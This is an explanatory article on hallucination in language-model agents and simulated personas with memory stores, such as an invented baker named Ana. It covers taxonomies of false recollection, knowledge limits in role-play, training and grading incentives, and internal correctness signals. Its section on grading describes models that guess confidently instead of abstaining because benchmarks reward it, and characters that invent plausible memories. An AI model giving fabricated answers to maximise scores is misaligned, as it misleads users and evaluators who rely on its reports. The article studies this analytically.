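# Hallucination in LLM agents and what it does to simulated personas with memories

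## How a simulated person remembers, and what counts as a false recollection

A simulated person is a character whose speech and actions a language model generates. Developers write a persona, which describes who the character is (name, age, history, relationships, views), and keep a memory store, a written record of what has happened to the character so far. They expect the character to speak and act consistently with both. Game developers use such characters to fill a town with people who remember the player. Trainers use them as practice partners, such as a simulated patient for a medical student to question. Social researchers survey them, or place a few dozen in a simulated town and track how a rumour spreads. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) lists role-playing, social simulation and open-world games among the applications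 that depend on memory.

Simulated personas sometimes recount events that never happened to them as fluently as events that did. This is possible because of how the language model generates their text.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To produce a reply, the system typically draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the reply is complete. The system produces a sentence that begins "I remember" in the same way as any other sentence.

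Suppose the text ends with "On Tuesday I met Marco at the". If the word "market" appears near Marco's name earlier in the text, the model is likely to give it a high probability. But "café" and "station" also get some probability, since people in novels and letters often meet there. If the model samples "café", the tokens that follow will tend to suit a café, for example by describing a table by the window.

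In pre-training, developers adjust a model to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in that text carry no "true" or "false" labels. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, observes that accuracy is not the direct goal of token prediction, and that a model gets facts right to the extent that the right tokens are also the probable ones.

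The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a second stage of training, called post-training, in which developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs and penalise others. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The finished product is therefore more than a raw text predictor. However, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its 2026 account of a "persona selection model" that one can still view even an ordinary chat assistant as a character the model simulates.

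Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little of a past such a character has. A model told to think of an object does not settle on one, as a human player would; each of its answers only has to fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then has the system regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. As a simple remedy, they mention letting the agent write the object down in a note hidden from the guesser. A memory store serves the same purpose for a simulated person's whole life.

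### What the model receives when a character speaks

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can observe, remember, plan and act. Its memories are stored outside the model. Zhang and colleagues divide memory operations into writing, management and reading. The system writes an entry when something happens, manages the store by occasionally merging, summarising or deleting entries, and reads from it when the character has to act. It usually fetches only some entries, a step called retrieval, because a long record may not fit into the prompt, and irrelevant entries can distract the model even when the whole record fits.

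Ana is an invented character whose persona describes a baker who has never left her town. Her memory store contains only that she met Marco at the market on Tuesday and that he is looking for work. On Thursday, a neighbour comes into the bakery and asks what she and Marco talked about. The system assembles a prompt from the persona, the retrieved memories and the current situation, and the model continues the text as Ana.

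That is all the past Ana has. She never spent years behind the counter, and she has no face to put to Marco's name. But in training the model learned a great many patterns about bakers, markets and men out of work, and it can use them to supply the sort of detail the neighbour's question calls for. Here are some replies it might produce.

| Ana's reply | What her persona and store contain | Kind of answer |
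|---|---|---|
| "Over lunch he told me about his sister's wedding." | Nothing about a lunch, a sister or a wedding | Unsupported |
| "His new job. He started at the mill on Monday." | On Tuesday Marco was looking for work | Contradicts the store |
| "Old times. We met when I had a bakery in Lisbon." | Ana has never left her town | Contradicts the persona |
| "He's looking for work. I don't remember what else he said." | Marco is looking for work, and nothing more | Honest abstention |

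The lunch, the job at the mill and the bakery in Lisbon are false recollections, which are statements an agent makes about its own past that its record contradicts or does not support. Embellishment is a milder case. "He's looking for work, and he looked so tired, poor man" reports a true memory but adds a detail that is not in the record. "I don't remember" is the right answer only because the record does not contain the rest of the conversation. If it did, the same answer would be a failure to recall.

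Researchers can provoke these failures on purpose. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for systems that remember facts about a user, includes questions about details nobody mentioned, to test whether the system makes something up, and questions with a false premise, which the system should correct. Ana might be asked "What is Marco's sister called?" as a question of the first kind and "How does Marco like his new job?" as one of the second.

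Ana's reply can also go wrong before the model starts writing it. If retrieval returns the meeting at the market but misses the entry about work, a cheerful remark about Marco's job would contradict her stored memories but nothing in the prompt. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats retrieving and updating memories as sources of error in their own right.

### Hallucination and its two standard divisions

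Hallucination is the general term for fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements about the world as well.

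Both senses are still used, as the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality error conflicts with the real world. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model naming Dammam instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error departs from the text or instructions the model received, whether or not the output is true.

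The other standard division is by how the output departs from its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds information that the source neither supports nor refutes. Cossio imagines an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Writing in a summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic hallucination, and adding that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic one. Extrinsic additions may be true. Alansari and Luqman give the example of an answer about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* that also gives 1797 as the year she completed the manuscript, which the source doesn't mention.

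Authors use these terms differently. Cossio notes that faithfulness errors and intrinsic errors largely overlap. Cossio also counts any output inconsistent with the training data as extrinsic, which is a different test from whether the output goes beyond a given document. The document-based meaning is the useful one for a character with a memory store. Under that meaning, Ana's story about the mill is intrinsic and what she says about her lunch is extrinsic. Neither is a factuality error in the ordinary sense, because there is no real Marco to check against.

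Whether the lunch counts as an error depends on the definition, and Liu and colleagues use a narrower one than most. They classify each claim as true, false or unknown relative to a chosen body of facts, and call an output a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. If the simulation logs everything Ana does, a lunch missing from the record did not happen and the claim is false, but if the record keeps only highlights, the claim is unknown. The broader term "false recollection" covers the lunch in both cases. That seems right for a simulated person, because the neighbour hears a definite statement about Tuesday that nothing in the record supports.

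In one unusual audit, unsupported scenes outnumbered contradicted ones by more than seventeen to one. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked a book of 366 daily entries that language models had written in the first person about Renze's life. The documented inputs were a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day, and did not include records of that life. Independent records corroborated the central scene on only 12 days. On 227 days the entry placed an invented scene in a real setting or among real people, on 108 it had no connection to the records, and on 19 it asserted something the records contradict.

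These figures should be read with care because an AI system assigned the verdicts, independent re-raters often disagreed about what counts as a real setting, and some uncorroborated scenes may have happened without leaving a trace. The figures also don't measure how often an agent with a full memory store would fail, since the models had almost nothing to remember. They do suggest that models fill the gap with scenes that sound like the person's life, which a check for contradictions alone would mostly miss.

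### Why a persona needs its own standard of truth

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering might call it correct.

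They resolve this by making three choices explicit. A *reference world* fixes what is true. A *view function* determines which part of that world the model can see. A *conflict policy* determines which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For Ana, the reference world is the record of the simulated town, the view is whatever the system puts in the prompt, and the sensible policy is that the record overrides anything the model learned in training. "I had lunch with Marco" is then true if the town's record contains the lunch, even though it never happened in the real world.

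*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on this scheme, uses artificial worlds such as grids and chess games, where a program can compute the truth exactly. The strongest models were nearly perfect on what they directly observed but still made errors about what they had observed earlier, the kind of error that matters most for a character with a past.

A correct fact can also be the wrong thing for a persona to say. *Character-LLM* (2023) called this "character hallucination" and gave the example of an ancient Roman who is asked how to write Python and should be confused rather than start coding. The same applies to facts within the story. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "factual overreach" for a character stating something true in its story that it had no way of knowing. In its example, Inspector Lestrade confirms a correct deduction that Holmes made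 at Baker Street, although Lestrade was not there. Ana would overreach in the same way if she told the neighbour that the mill is hiring because the vacancy is in the game's data, when nobody in town has told her about it.

A simulated character should decline to answer questions about things it doesn't know, and retrieving more facts can make it worse at this. Tang and colleagues wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels, including some that the character should decline. A plain retrieval system that searched the story without considering what each character knew answered 63.8% of the answerable questions correctly, but declined only 10.0% of those it should have declined.

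All six models tested in *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) answered some questions in character even though they had recognised that the character would not know the answer. *CHARM* used 40 real and fictional characters. It asked each model whether the character knew of some modern concept or outside person, and separately asked a concrete question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer" among the five options. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recognised the limit of the character's knowledge in 91.3% of cases and respected it in 18.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model, recognised it in 94.0% and respected it in 64.4%. The exact rates may not carry over to open conversation, because a list of ready-made answers may make models more likely to answer.

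Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, comes closer to a working simulation. Games often give the model a full description of the scene, including things its character did not perceive. Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, and subtracted the replies that named the twin's fact to remove the effect of lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), characters used speech in a language they did not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at 72 points above. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so, which shows that current models can limit a character to what it could know. But this ability is not always stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the wording and layout of the prompt but not the facts.

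### Where the views differ

This description is mostly undisputed. The disagreement is about why a model fills the gap in Ana's Tuesday with a lunch, and how much that matters.

One view is that models fabricate because of how developers train and grade them, since a guess can earn credit where "I don't know" earns none. Another is that models have some usable signal of what they know but don't reliably act on it. Han and colleagues measured a gap between recognising a limit and respecting it, which makes this second view worth testing, though the limits of a character's knowledge differ from the limits of the model's knowledge. People who build memory systems tend to attribute fabrication to gaps in the record or poor retrieval, and think Ana will have less reason to invent if both improve.

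Others doubt that all invention is a fault. No persona description lists everything, and an Ana who answered every question about her childhood with "I don't remember" would be a poor character. Alansari and Luqman distinguish creativity from hallucination by saying that creativity is deliberate, but they concede a grey zone in creative writing, and a simulated person falls largely within it. A player may enjoy hearing about the sister's invented wedding, but it is a problem for a social researcher who counts it as data about how people in the town behave. On the most critical view, such inventions undermine the use of simulation as evidence.

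Experiments can help show how to fix false memories and how serious they are. If models have a working check on correctness, better prompts or training might bring it into use, but otherwise the check has to come from outside. The repair also depends on whether false memories enter when the system writes an entry, when it retrieves one, or only when the model composes the reply. An invented lunch that Ana mentions once and forgets matters much less than one that the system saves to her store, that she later draws conclusions from, and that the neighbour passes on to the rest of the town.

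## The view that fabrication follows from how models are trained and graded

On this view, Ana's invented lunch needs no special explanation, because we should expect it from ordinary training and grading. Most of the mathematics behind the view comes from Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, and their co-authors.

### What the loss function rewards

Pre-training adjusts a model to lower a single number, the loss. The September 2025 paper from OpenAI, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, uses the standard one:

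L(p̂) = the average of −log p̂(x), over documents x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution that the training documents come from, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to document x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens. If the next word in a document is "market", it adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 when the model gave it one hundredth.

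The formula does not depend on whether anybody went to a market. It rewards the model for giving high probability to sentences in the training text, whether they are true or false, and gives no reward for a true sentence that nobody wrote down. False sentences outside the training text are penalized only indirectly, because any probability the model gives them is unavailable for the training documents. That penalty works well against misspellings, since correct spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. A stranger's birthday follows no such pattern, so the penalty does little to prevent the model from getting it wrong.

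Another factor is that the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that a learner that settles on too broad a rule will never see a counterexample if all its examples are correct. For example, if the true rule is "even numbers" and the learner has settled on "whole numbers", then 2, 8 and 14 all fit the wrong rule.

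Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a related result about hallucination detectors. Their detector sees true statements one after another, can check whether the model would produce a given statement, and must eventually reach the right verdict on whether the model ever produces a false one. Reaching that verdict is exactly as hard as identifying the whole set of true statements from examples, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed.

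So the obstacle is the lack of labelled errors, which developers can supply after pre-training. The theorem doesn't establish how many they would need, because it puts no limit on the number of examples the detector gets.

### Judging a text and producing one

OpenAI's paper goes further and puts a lower limit on how often a model errs. It derives this limit by comparing text generation with the seemingly easier task of telling valid text from errors.

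The proof uses a hypothetical test called the Is-It-Valid problem, which divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn with equal probability from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Developers don't run this test in training.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for the test, because it gives every text a probability. Label a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. For any training distribution free of errors, and any base model (a model straight out of pre-training), the authors prove that

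err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- **err** is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the threshold rule labels wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model produces a text from that group and how often the training distribution does.

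Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance. δ measures miscalibration in a weaker sense, at only one threshold. Pre-training tends to make δ small. If it were not zero, scaling the probabilities of the whole group above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should have done so by the end of training.

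In the proof, the threshold rule can go wrong by accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives any accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces that error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test.

The rule can also go wrong by rejecting valid text. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the threshold. A calibrated model must then put about 30% of its own output below the threshold too. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears here as well, since valid texts are half of the test and the rejected ones are therefore only 15% of it.

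If a person's birthday never appeared in training, and we ignore "I don't know" for now, one date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly but gets the one valid date wrong. That date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

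### Birthdays and a tuna sandwich

Some birthdays appear thousands of times in real training text and others never appear, so the overall error rate depends on how many are missing. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them from the share of observations that occur exactly once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a one in five chance of being a new species.

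OpenAI's paper applies this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and the birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

The "about" hides some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the full statement is

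err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training items and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion items and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%, less δ. With a million items it is under 8%. The authors also show that a suitable algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much stronger.

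Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved a version of this result without prompts or "I don't know" answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which first appeared in 2023. Their example, which is closer to Ana's case than birthdays are, is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were so good. A phone keyboard ought to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and a model that predicts such sentences well can also write them. But nearly all the sentences of this kind that could be made up are false, because the possible lunches vastly outnumber the ones people ate. If half of such sentences occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes.

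The same reasoning fits references to books and articles less well. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet authors advertise their work, so few titles appear only once and there should be no statistical pressure to invent them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reply in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revision of the 2025 paper, that the bound is only a minimum and that a neural network may store titles poorly. That is fair, but it means the count of one-off facts explains only some of the errors.

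Other errors are not caused by missing facts. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because models receive words as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why later training has not removed the errors

Post-training could in principle turn all these guesses into "I don't know", and it has reduced hallucination a good deal, but it hasn't eliminated it. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

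The second half of the argument is that fabrication also results from how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and 0 from abstaining. A guess never scores less than an abstention, so always guessing maximizes a model's expected score.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in OpenAI's paper give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and it may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

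The effect shows up in published scores. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and score a correct answer as 1 point, "I don't know" as 0, and a wrong answer as a loss of t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75% answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, which is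 the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 to see whether stated penalties would make a simple fix for hallucination look worth adopting. With the fix, a model answers the question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the results on SimpleQA when the questions did not mention scoring. The rates of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and penalty scores, so rounding may shift them by a point.

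| Model | Right, without fix | Right, with fix | Wrong, without fix | Wrong, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a change that cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same change improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, the researchers used a different version, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

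The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a trained model the penalty for an error evidently does not replace training it differently. The experiment did not change the training, but *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" during reinforcement learning gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

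This half of the argument is less certain than the theorem. It takes only a few lines to prove that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score. But a review of benchmarks can't show whether leaderboards are what keeps developers from fixing the problem, because that depends on how companies make decisions. GPT-5-mini is slight evidence that they aren't, since OpenAI released it even though abstaining lowered its accuracy.

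### What the theorem does not cover

OpenAI's paper attributes these errors to fitting the distribution of text, not to "autocomplete", the production of text one token at a time. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents is equivalent to a series of next-token probabilities, so a model that produced whole paragraphs at once would face the same bound.

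The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable either. A model that always abstains never makes an error, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

A model that always abstains is free of errors because it no longer matches the distribution of text, which makes δ large. Suppose real text contains answers to 90% of birthday questions and "I don't know" for the other 10%. The model produces "I don't know" ten times as often as the text does, so δ is 0.9 and the right-hand side of the inequality falls below zero.

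The theorem therefore gives a strong bound only for well-fitted base models. Post-training deliberately moves a model away from that fit. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala expected this trade-off. They also cite evidence that a model's internal states contain signs of when it is hallucinating. This is compatible with the bound, which concerns only the model's outputs.

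### Proofs that no model can avoid hallucination

Other proofs support a stronger claim that covers all language models, however they are trained. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers. They assume a "ground truth" function f that gives the one correct answer to every question, and count any answer that differs from f's as a hallucination.

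Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. They then construct f so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

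The result is stronger if f's answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model h₅ is then wrong about s₅ and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong about infinitely many. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot remove all its hallucinations by checking its own work.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds other kinds of argument. One uses the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will ever finish. No algorithm can do this for all programs, so a model that has to answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many of them. Another is that a model of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

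Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but doubt that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. If a model hallucinates often, they argue, its data or its algorithm is to blame.

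That seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't answer the birthday argument. Suzuki and colleagues put Kalai and Vempala's result outside their scope because they assume good enough training data, which for one-off facts would have to include the facts themselves.

OpenAI replies to the impossibility claims with the example of a program that answers from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether abstention counts as hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the ground-truth function f gives a different answer, but they concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also concede that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model that receives information about f from outside its training samples, for example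 from a database.

### What follows for Ana

None of these works studies simulated people, so applying them to Ana is an inference. The impossibility proofs hardly affect her, because they rely on a truth constructed so that every model gets some of it wrong, while the events of Ana's week are a finite record that a simple program could look up. Her memory store is also the kind of outside information that Xu and colleagues exempt.

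The tuna sandwich example is much closer to Ana's situation. Her Tuesday is in no training data, so pre-training could not teach the model what Marco said. If the prompt contains the fact, the model can repeat it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, because one could check its output against the source and discard the mismatches.

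If the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the model can only abstain or invent one, apart from the occasional lucky guess. A well-fitted base model would abstain about as often as people do in similar text. In novels and interviews, someone asked what she and a friend talked about two days ago usually gives an answer.

If this view is right, false recollections should be common when the prompt lacks the answer and rare when it contains it. The evidence so far is mixed. The many unsupported scenes in Renze's audit fit the prediction, but models on *HalluWorld* also made mistakes about their own earlier observations, which missing facts do not explain.

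A better memory store would leave fewer gaps in a persona's memory, but it wouldn't change how the model handles the gaps that remain. OpenAI's paper makes this point about models that search documents before answering. When the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

Grading could push Ana further towards invention than it pushes an ordinary chatbot. If a judge rates her replies for believability without seeing her record, an invented answer about the sister's wedding earns credit for being plausible, whereas a guess in a quiz earns credit only if it is correct. A fluent model can nearly always produce a plausible answer, while "I don't remember" may seem evasive. The WildBench rubric creates a similar incentive, though it was not written for characters.

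The penalty rule could correct this only if the judge has the record. Suppose a guess about the rest of Ana's conversation with Marco has a 5% chance of matching a complete log. Even with the mild penalty of 1, the guess has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, while "I don't remember what else he said" scores 0. If the log contains only highlights, the designers would first have to decide whether an unsupported claim counts as wrong.

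## The view that models have a check on correctness but use it unreliably

Researchers have measured signs, in language models' outputs and internal computations, of whether a model can answer a question. A model can therefore check what it writes about facts about the world, although people sometimes argue that it can't because it only predicts the next token and has nothing to compare its answer with.

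On this view, models fabricate because these signs influence the reply too weakly or in the wrong way. Ana's model might detect that her record mentions no lunch and still write about one. If so, developers could prevent some false recollections by using information the model already has.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Some of the early evidence came from Anthropic. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct, which they called P(True). *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, describes how to compute it. The model receives its own question and answer in a new prompt that asks whether the answer is true or false. Then

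P(True) = T / (T + F)

where T is the probability the model gives to "true" as its next token and F the probability it gives to "false". If T is 0.6 and F is 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

Kadavath and colleagues found these estimates informative on a wide range of tasks. The estimates improved when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated.

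A model's answer to "do you know?" can also conflict with its response to the question itself. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer. In another, the model said it didn't know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the two kinds of reply more consistent. These examples don't show how often such conflicts occur, but they are a reason not to rely on asking Ana whether she really remembers something.

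### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a check. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. They then tested their hypothesis on the original model by turning features up or down and observing what it wrote.

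Researchers tested a model with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not recognise. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user's message to the Claude assistant asked which sport he plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

The apology depended on a group of "can't answer" features. The user-assistant conversation format seems to activate these features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". Turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

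This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name, and this kept it from refusing. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name is less familiar.

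Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

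In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested the models on players, films, cities and songs, counting an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The best ones worked across all four types of entity. For example, a feature for unknown entities was active on "Turquoise Submarine" when it was presented as a Beatles song, and a feature for known entities was active on "Yellow Submarine".

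Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They added a scaled copy of the feature's direction to the activation. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The added vector was about twice as large as the activation, so this experiment also used an unnaturally strong intervention.

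Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any training to refuse, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Pre-training apparently produced a familiarity signal, which later training connected to saying "I don't know".

That connection differs between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite default, in which the models attempt an answer unless something triggers a refusal. Among 32,768 features, it found one that produced the opening token of a refusal, but no comparable feature that marked wrong answers. A wrong answer seemed to be an ordinary attempt with the fact missing. The paper attributes the difference in defaults to post-training, which is also a major cause of hallucination according to the training view.

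### Signals that do not control the reply

Researchers can also look for signs of correctness without tracing a mechanism. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. The probe in *Confidently Wrong* applies logistic regression to activations taken two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and averaged over the answer's tokens. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so a game studio that rents a model through an ordinary web interface could not use one.

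*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Azaria and Mitchell showed that such classifiers predicted the truth of statements better than the probability the model gave to the text. It also cites 2025 work that predicted whether an answer would be correct from activations on the question alone. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

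But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether what it says is true, so a probe of those states may not be detecting truth. In the Karpathy error, for example, the link between Karpathy and deep learning is real and well learned, so a false answer based on it might produce internal states similar to those of a correct recollection.

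Internal probes may also have less of an advantage over a model's answers than it seemed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with the model's output margin, which is how far its score for one verdict exceeds its score for the other. In an invented example, a model judging whether statements are true scores "true" above "false" by about 5 points on correct statements and 2 points on incorrect ones, so it calls all of them true. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 3.5 separates them without a probe. The study found that a misplaced cutoff of this kind accounted for most of the gap between probes and answers. This supports the idea that models have a check on correctness but use it poorly, though it weakens the case for hidden knowledge that never affects the output.

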